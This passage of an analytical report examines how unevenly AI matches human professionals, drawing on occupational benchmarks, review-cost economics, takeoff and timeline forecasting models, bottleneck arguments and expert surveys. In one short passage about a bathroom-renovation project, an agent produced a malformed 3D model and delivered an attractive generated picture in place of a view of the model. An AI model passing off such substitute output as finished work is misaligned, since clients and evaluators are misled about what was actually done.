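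By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8 per cent, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Better models account for only part of the increase. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, while the new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

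Scale AI reported that the early successes were mostly sound effects, logos and similar audio or images, with some reports and data projects. The agents did much worse when they had to edit existing material or follow a detailed brief. One task was to redesign a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier ones, but its prongs still looked crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of the model.

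AI's success didn't fall as tasks took people longer, whereas in the MIT study it fell slightly. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game among the quick jobs that AI still can't do, while AI finishes in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. These results support the flat curve with much more realistic tasks. They also make the unevenness harder to predict, because an employer can't tell from how long a job takes whether AI can do it.

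### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 per cent of GDPval's comparisons but in 6.3 per cent of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Both tests use roughly the same standard to score each piece of work, so the scoring method can't explain much of the difference.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Freelancers had sold the work to clients |
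| Usual product | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best early score | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score found for 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the length of the freelance projects and partly to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. The later finding that success doesn't fall with project length makes the second explanation the stronger one. The Remote Labor Index uses projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, so it contains a lot of design and animation and very little of the research and writing that make up much of GDPval.

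The available software also affects the results. Programs such as Photoshop don't work on the Linux computers that the agents ran on, so the agents had to use free alternatives. A freelancer who had to switch to unfamiliar software would also do worse.

A supporter of the single-event view can therefore set aside much of the Remote Labor Index as perceptual work, but not every failure is perceptual. In one ring project that Scale AI describes, the agent ignored the client's file and produced two rings that didn't match each other. An agent that ignores the client's files would also fail at non-perceptual work, such as making a spreadsheet.

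The two tests also allow a rough estimate of the time between AI reaching parity on one and on the other. AI passed parity on GDPval around the end of 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, its odds of success grew about sevenfold in roughly eight months. At that rate, AI would match freelancers on half the projects by early 2027, a little over a year after it passed parity on GDPval. Two scores from different set-ups are a poor basis for a forecast, but they show how quickly a very large gap can close. In February 2026, the gap between the two tests, 74 per cent against 4 per cent, might have suggested a delay of many years.

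The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models, then used it on two new ones. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, over twice as many. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice, for instance, that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, and AI judges are bad at that for the same reason that AI designers are. Catalini and colleagues warned about this failure.

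### When the task doesn't come with everything it needs

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the MIT study all give the AI one set of instructions with the relevant information attached. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 per cent of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain figures or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

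Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant material instead. In its 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, the AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files, abandoned drafts and documents about other clients. The tasks take people only about two hours, and roughly 90 per cent need just a written answer. Yet according to Brand and Burnham, the best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Poor vision is unlikely to explain such a low score on mostly written work. However, the test's developers revised tasks to make them harder for AI and marked answers against a list of requirements, so the score can't be compared directly with GDPval's 74 per cent.

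Researchers at Epoch AI have tested AI on their own jobs. In February, Anson Ho found that it failed all the tasks he tried to hand over. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) extended the test to some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The AI had to gather its own context and use the same tools as the staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. As with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, this doesn't mean they finished 65 per cent of the tasks.

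Even these tests consist of separate assignments, but a job also involves deciding which assignments matter. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* describes a support specialist at a software company who learns about new faults as they appear and must judge when and whom to ask for help. The experts who contributed to the essay expected learning and memory to be among the last obstacles, which is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. None of the occupational tests would detect progress in these abilities, because every task starts afresh.

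AI that succeeds on these tests may therefore change jobs before it eliminates them. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do. They compare the benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow part of what programmers do.

### Where people use AI

In *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with Claude to the occupational tasks listed in O*NET. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

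AI is not necessarily closest to expert level in the work it is used for most. People use Claude most for programming, but models in the MIT study did better on office support (63.9 per cent) than on computing and mathematics (55.6 per cent). Programmers may use AI more because they already work in text, can test the result immediately and tend to try new software early. The conversation records also come from only one company's customers, and a conversation about a legal question counts as legal use whether or not the answer was right.

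The cost of checking helps explain why use and ability differ. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens if a professional has AI attempt a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

$$C = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where *M* is the cost of running the AI, *R* the cost of reviewing its work, *w* the chance that the work is good enough and *H* the cost of a professional doing the task. On GDPval, *H* averaged $361 and *R* averaged $86. Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, which made it 474 times cheaper than a professional. But it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time, so the whole process cost about $307 and was only 1.18 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, a professional would have saved money by not using AI.

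If running the AI costs almost nothing, using it saves money once *w* exceeds $R/H$, which is about 24 per cent on these figures. The threshold is higher for work that is expensive to check, so people could start using AI years apart in two occupations where it is equally good. The cost of review also limits the savings from further improvement. Even a perfect AI would cost $86 per task if someone reviewed everything it did, and a professional costs only about 4.2 times as much. The calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake, which could keep AI out of some occupations even at a high success rate.

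Mertens and colleagues also cite the expense of connecting AI to a company's own information, which may be too high for small firms, and legal restrictions on using it. Robots show how large the gap between ability and use can become, although physical work is outside the claim. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

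## Forecasting models and the gap before full automation

Employers can take years to use an ability that AI already has, so most forecasting models predict only when AI will have it. These models need estimates of how much harder the last tasks are for AI than the first, and how quickly AI will close that gap once it helps to improve itself.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

The researcher Tom Davidson made an early attempt to model takeoff in 2023 with his Full Takeoff Model. He defined takeoff as the period between AI being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20 per cent. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency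 of the software.

As AI does more of the research, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more. But each further improvement takes more research than the one before.

Suppose that doing every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing the first fifth. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, takeoff lasts four years. If automation raises that growth to a hundredfold each year after the first two years, takeoff lasts three years.

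The model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's own settings. Computing power and software improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data measure the pace of progress, so they don't show whether Davidson was right about the gap between the first tasks to be automated and the last.

### How the AI Futures Model produces its dates

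The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, uses a model that starts from AI test results and tracks AI's ability to do AI research through several milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all the human researchers as well |
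| TEDAI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The forecast for the automated coder originally relied on METR's time horizons. The model extrapolates the growth of these horizons, and each forecaster guesses how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years of human work to one, at 80 per cent reliability. That requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which shortens the forecast by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

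The shape of the growth affects the forecasts more. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time instead, his date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034.

An automated coder can set up experiments faster, but someone still has to choose which ones to run and interpret the results, a skill the project calls research taste. If AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, the superhuman AI researcher follows quickly; otherwise, people remain necessary for longer.

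Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on whether its improving research taste makes up for good ideas becoming harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste were improving. But in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings got faster. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months with each 20 per cent longer than the last, or about 17 months with each 30 per cent shorter. More computing power would shorten both times.

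None of these calculations involves law, medicine or management. The model estimates ability at everything else from ability at AI research, using a conversion the project calls very rough. The model's date for TEDAI therefore assumes that other abilities follow research ability fairly closely, which is much of what supporters of the single-event view need to prove.

### The last programming tasks

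The model does allow for unevenness within programming. The AI Futures Project explains in a later 2026 update that one setting controls whether AI masters programming tasks nearly all at once or takes much longer to master some hard ones. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100 per cent, AI would get ever closer to doing every task but never get there. The forecasters find that unrealistic, so they let the curve level off slightly above 100 per cent, and AI can do every task once the curve reaches 100.

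The time AI takes to go from half the tasks to all of them depends heavily on how far above 100 per cent the curve levels off. With a standard S-shaped curve and steadily growing ability, it takes 50 per cent longer if the curve levels off at 101 per cent than at 105. Data on the tasks AI can do today give little evidence of which level is right, because the two curves are almost the same until near the end.

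The update also introduced a simpler way to date the automated coder, using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is $U_0$ today, doubles in this sense every *d* months and must reach $U_{AC}$, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

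Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which give a wait of about 21 months. The current uplift is very uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months.

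The project also extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, and its three methods give similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because of this agreement. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views.

### The gaps in the forecasts

In December 2025 Lifland gave superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of following the automated coder within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three years. The model by itself gave 26 and 43 per cent. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip development, chip production and the wider economy. Any superintelligent AI would also meet the standard for TEDAI, so his probability of TEDAI within three years of the automated coder must be at least 60 per cent.

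Over the next three months, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for TEDAI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones changed little.

A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* read its charts as giving a 50 per cent chance of TEDAI by July 2029, and a reply in the comments confirmed this. The forecast must be Kokotajlo's, because Lifland's median for the automated coder alone was a year later. This puts Kokotajlo's medians for the automated coder and TEDAI about a year apart. According to the same exchange, TEDAI includes visual and spatial work, such as matching an expert mechanical engineer at designing a machine with hundreds of parts, so the forecast does not exclude perceptual work.

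The time between two medians can differ greatly from the median gap. Suppose there are three equally likely futures.

| | Years to automated coder | Gap | Years to TEDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Future B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Future C | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| **Median** | **5** | **1** | **9** |

The medians for the two milestones are four years apart, although the median gap is one year. Kokotajlo could likewise expect a gap much longer or shorter than a year.

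In the later 2026 update, Halstead adjusted the gap from the automated coder to TEDAI directly. He gave each simulation a maximum gap of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He thinks AI will also automate hardware research, which would make a gap of more than five years quite unlikely. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps must happen one after another in ways the model leaves out. All the project's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so the real gap could be longer if a government or company slowed development.

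Part of the gap also comes from the definitions. The project counts AI as an automated coder once a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. A company might prefer this because AI is fast and cheap, even if its best programmers still write better code. TEDAI, by contrast, has to match the best experts. AI may therefore need some of the time between the two milestones to go from replacing programmers as a group to matching the best of them.

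### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt expects AI to exceed people at everything, including learning new things, three months to four years after AI R&D is fully automated. The estimate probably dates from 2026, because he gave it alongside a 25 per cent chance of full automation within two and a half years. In a post for Redwood Research in spring 2026, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent.

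That revision concerned the date of full automation. His other remarks about the gap are mixed. He wrote in the comments on the Redwood Research post that earlier dates for TEDAI tend to go with a faster takeoff. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's update, apparently also Greenblatt, expected the automated coder sooner and TEDAI later than Lifland did, which implies a longer gap.

Greenblatt's post also describes a large gap within software. He estimated that AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, where he had expected a factor of about four. On these tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting the program until it passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Other tasks require better judgement, which Greenblatt thinks is improving much more slowly. At four months per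 doubling, a factor of 20 is about 17 months of progress, and the gap will widen if AI keeps improving faster on the easily checked tasks.

One commenter thought that some of this gap came from how Greenblatt measured it. Rebuilding a complicated program might take one person years, but a large team of people could also do it if each member spent a few days fixing one failed test and then left. On that view, AI's lead in such tasks reflects how easily they can be divided, and AI may be no better at work that one person has to keep track of as a whole. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that an AI with this limitation could still speed up AI R&D considerably.

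AI's judgement may be improving faster than he expected. He wrote that, at the current rate of progress, AI would probably take at least several years to match the best researchers' taste. A few months later, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tests of research taste. However, these tests use questions with checkable answers, and the expert humans may be well below the level of the best researchers.

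### What remains at human speed

Even a few tasks that AI can't do may greatly limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose that a share *s* of the work continues at human speed, while AI makes the rest *k* times as fast. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{k}}$$

However large *k* becomes, *S* can't exceed $1/s$. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

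| Work still at human speed | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If 5 per cent of the work isn't automated, the total speed-up can't exceed 20 times. Automating four-fifths of that remainder raises the limit to 100 times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, so a forecast of very fast progress depends on the tasks for which there is the least evidence.

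The formula assumes the remaining work takes as long as it did before. A company could reassign its programmers to that work, and if they halved the time it took, the limit would double. But extra staff can't help much if the work is waiting for an experiment to finish. The AI Futures Model includes this kind of limit, because automated coders would soon need more computing power for experiments than the company had.

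Bottlenecks in AI research could also delay AI from catching up in other fields, such as law or management. Automated research can help it catch up only once research is much faster, and that may not happen until AI can do nearly all of the research.

### Chains of tasks

Amdahl's law treats the remaining work as one block, but where the remaining steps fall also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final result.

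Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, writes a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, the data scientist only has to check the report. A longer chain needs no extra checking, but it is more likely to go wrong at some step.

As an invented example of how a weak step affects a chain, suppose a person needs 60 minutes for each of the three middle steps, or 30 minutes to brief the AI and check its work. The AI has to start again after a failure. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the first and third of these steps, and with probability *q* at the second.

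| Chance of success at the weak step (*q*) | AI does all three as a chain | A person does the weak step |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 185 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 28% | 132 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 40% | 93 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 90% | 41 minutes | 127 minutes |

Improving the AI from 20 to 28 per cent changes nothing, because the person still does the weak step. Just above 29 per cent, it takes less time to give the AI all three steps. At 40 per cent, using the AI for the weak step alone would still take an average of 75 minutes of briefing and checking, while the person could do the step in 60. The AI takes over the step anyway, because giving it all three saves a separate round of checking.

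AI helps less with a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. Three steps that AI gets right 90 per cent of the time each take 41 minutes as a chain but 100 minutes if other work separates them. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where AI can do much of the preparation in one go, with tutoring, where preparation alternates with responses to the student.

Tests of the theory used occupational tasks and records of how people use Claude. Steps done by AI tended to occur next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer steps in those where the suitable steps were more scattered. The evidence is indirect, partly because a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

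The theory affects how to interpret the dates when AI takes over different jobs. A small improvement in one ability can move a whole series of steps to AI at once, even if AI matched people at the other steps years earlier. Abilities that arrived at widely different times would then seem to have arrived together.

### When a bottleneck breaks

In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick makes a similar argument without the mathematics. He advises readers to watch bottlenecks rather than benchmarks because when a bottleneck breaks, "everything behind it comes flooding through."

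His example from medical research shows how much work a small obstacle can delay. A team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. This took two days, when it would normally take about twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, but because of them a person still had to finish the reviews.

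If that remaining work took even 1 per cent of the original twelve years, it would take one person about six weeks, compared with two days for everything else. Giving the AI access to email and the missing files would therefore speed up the whole process far more than making it better at reading studies.

Mollick observes that each advance in AI so far has left new gaps for people to fill, and he expects many more, so he doesn't conclude that AI will soon replace people altogether. Some bottlenecks don't depend on AI's ability. If AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results.

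His argument supports sudden automation within a type of work, such as making presentations or reviewing medical studies. It supports the single-event view only if one weakness holds AI back in nearly all the fields where it still trails experts. Poor long-term memory is the best candidate in the earlier comparisons of abilities, but improving it wouldn't provide missing training data or make results easier to check.

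### The dispute over a plateau

Forecasters also disagree about whether automated AI research would remove its own bottlenecks. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre where Toner works, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

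| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and faster progress soon overcomes the remaining obstacles |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities resist automation and limit the whole |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

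In the expanding-pie pattern, the remaining share *s* in the bottleneck formula doesn't fall to zero, because new tasks replace the ones AI takes over. A company might automate every research task on a list from 2025 and still need researchers for the new ones.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict its view. In their example, someone who expects slow progress points out that AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress replies that the model only needs better software tools. Since the workshop, AI has overtaken the human baseline on OSWorld's short computer tasks, as the optimist would have predicted. But a sceptic can now point to the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which the best systems still mostly fail.

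Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from programming to running experiments, then to proposing them, and finally to setting the direction of research. They also suggest tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. At the time of the workshop, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting direction, so AI could be close to full automation before much evidence appeared.

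Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies if AI research became fully automatic. Some found it obvious that an AI that could do all that research would succeed at most other things. Others thought, much as Reed does, that it would need a lot of data from each new field, or would have to learn by trial and error. If the second group is right, AI could match the best AI researchers well before it matches the best managers or biologists.

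The length of that delay depends largely on how efficiently the new systems learn. An AI that could learn a profession from a few examples would soon spread to many fields, but if it needed thousands, someone would have to collect them first. The workshop's participants had no estimate of the delay, but Toner and colleagues recommend measuring whether AI needs fewer examples as research becomes more automated.

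### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan said that no milestone AI companies might reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes self-improving AI seriously, but thinks it would not have this effect.

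Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a completely different layout, with power wherever a machine needed it, and to change how they hired and trained people. Narayanan expects companies to need similar changes before they get the full benefit of AI.

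He also argues that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up software work. Programmers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then deliver the product, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI mainly speeds up the writing and debugging, which he says were only about a third of the work. By the bottleneck formula, making that third instantaneous would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other parts are growing as code becomes cheaper.

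Reliability is another obstacle. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, in which case a company could safely use it for those. Or it might fail 30 per cent of the time at any task, which would make it much less useful. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

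Most of this argument concerns employment, so it could be right even if AI matched top experts in every field within a year. For example, Narayanan says AI came close to human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed more or less stable. Testing the single-event view would mean recording when AI matched the best translators, regardless of what happened to their jobs.

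The comparison with electricity also becomes weaker as AI improves. Factories gained little from electric power until they changed their layout to suit it. TEDAI, by definition, could do nearly everything a remote employee does, including attending meetings and asking colleagues for missing information. Companies could therefore gain a lot from it before they reorganised, although laws, customers and questions of responsibility might still slow them down.

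Narayanan thinks AI is much better at tasks that a computer can check, and that self-improving AI could soon become much faster and more efficient because speed and efficiency are easy to measure. He thinks AI is far behind people at connecting two apparently unrelated fields, a kind of creativity that researchers don't know how to test for. If his explanations, which he calls hypotheses, are right, AI could automate much of its own development and still trail the best scientists for a long time.

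### Whether AGI can have a date

Narayanan also objects to treating AGI as one milestone. He distinguishes four kinds of progress: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none of these implies any of the others. He agrees that AGI is already here if the term means that existing models could transform the economy, given a few decades of adaptation, but he thinks humanlike AI is still a long way off.

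The AI Futures Project largely avoids the problem by using narrower milestones. When it does publish a date for AGI, it means TEDAI. Uneven ability doesn't prevent such a definition from having a date. If $T_i$ is the crossing date for field *i*, AI has matched the experts in every field at

$$T_{\text{all}} = \max_i T_i$$

For example, if AI matches the best programmers in 2027, the best lawyers in 2029 and the best managers in 2034, then $T_{\text{all}}$ is 2034. The date exists as long as AI eventually matches the experts in each field and the list of fields stays the same. If progress keeps adding new kinds of work to the list, as in the expanding-pie pattern, the date can keep getting later.

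Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked. It finds that people who use the same definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

The date of AGI also doesn't determine how far apart in time AI matches the top experts in different fields. In the example, the date would still be 2034 if AI had matched the best programmers and lawyers only a month before the best managers.

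## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask when a single milestone will be reached, but some ask about several. The gaps between the predicted dates give a rough idea of how uneven respondents expect progress to be.

### Every task and every occupation

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which included two questions about complete automation. AI Impacts asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption.

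*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast of a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047. The equivalent date for every occupation is 2116, which is 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

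The same contradiction appears in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in 2016 expected the automation of all occupations to take 122 years. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives that round's dates as 2042 and 2098.

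| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows why the difference is so large. The forum post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives several possible reasons. Respondents may think that an occupation involves more than a list of tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work in detail may have reminded them of obstacles they did not think of when asked about "every task".

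The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year difference between their forecasts mostly reflects wording. It can't be an estimate of the spread of dates when AI will match top experts in different kinds of work. Both questions also include physical work. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi points this out about the question on tasks.

### How the answers become dates

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

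Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent chance within 10 years, 10 per cent within 20 and 20 per cent within 50. This person hasn't said when the chance will reach 50 per cent, so that date depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. Dates in the next century are especially likely to come from such extrapolation.

Averaging can also exaggerate small changes of opinion. If 45 per cent of respondents are certain of 2035 and the rest are certain of 2120, the average forecast reaches 50 per cent in 2120. If one respondent in ten then switches from 2120 to 2035, the average reaches 50 per cent in 2035, 85 years earlier.

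The answers to the two questions are much closer together at lower probabilities. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and the other authors report 10 per cent dates of 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation. A ten-year gap is still large, given that the two questions describe almost the same thing.

### Single tasks and the last occupation

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model. They expected two mathematical tasks to take much longer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports forecasts of 22 years for proving theorems that a top journal would publish and 27 years for solving famous open problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems.

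None of these tasks is perceptual, and their dates range from 2028 or earlier to 2050, a spread of at least 22 years. But the last task, solving famous open problems in mathematics, sets a much higher standard than the claim does, because most top mathematicians never solve one. Its 2050 date also conflicts with the rest of the survey, in which respondents expected AI to do every task three years earlier. Models already solve some research problems in mathematics, so the forecast of 22 years for publishable theorems now looks far too long.

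A 2022 AI Impacts survey came closer to asking when AI would match top human experts in the first and last kinds of work. Epoch AI, in a review of research on automation, reports that the median respondent expected AI to be able to do everything truck drivers or retail salespeople do in about 10 years. Respondents also named occupations they thought would be among the last that AI could fully perform, and the median date for the final ones was about 80 years away, which implies a spread of some 70 years.

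Little of that spread concerns the single-event view, because truck driving is physical work, and so is much of nursing, which some respondents named among the last occupations. Others named therapists, politicians, chief executives, philosophers and AI researchers, whose work is mostly cognitive. Putting AI researchers near the end also conflicts with the forecasting models in which AI automates its own research first and then uses that research to catch up in other fields.

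In an earlier survey, in 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 203 people at three machine-learning conferences what share of tasks AI could automate. According to Epoch AI's review, respondents thought AI could already automate about 20 per cent of tasks and would be able to automate about 60 per cent ten years later. If the share kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100 per cent 20 years after the survey. However, individual ten-year forecasts ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, and the survey didn't define what counted as automatable.

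### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is closer to the claim than either of AI Impacts' milestones. Its standard is lower than the top one in a thousand, but it also covers occupations that depend on vision.

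In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and would be later without that assumption.

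The panel also forecast when AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Comparing the two answers gives a rough estimate of the spread in timing.

| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | AGI, if before 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 | 19 years |

This is the best survey evidence against the single-event view, because both milestones concern mainly non-physical work and the same panel dated them. But the gap between the two dates may overstate the spread. An AI that reliably completes eight-hour tasks may be well short of the best programmers, so AI could match them later than the panel's date for the software milestone. The last occupation in which AI catches up might also depend on vision, which the claim excludes.

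The software forecasts look too cautious as well. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80 per cent reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the same group's median forecast for that milestone was 2030. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, AI would reach it in early 2027.

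Correcting for this caution could widen or narrow the spread. If the experts' forecasts are too late only for software, the gap between software and AGI is more than 20 years. If they underestimate AI in every field, the AGI date should also be earlier, possibly by more than the software date, which would narrow the gap.

### Single domains and bundled scenarios

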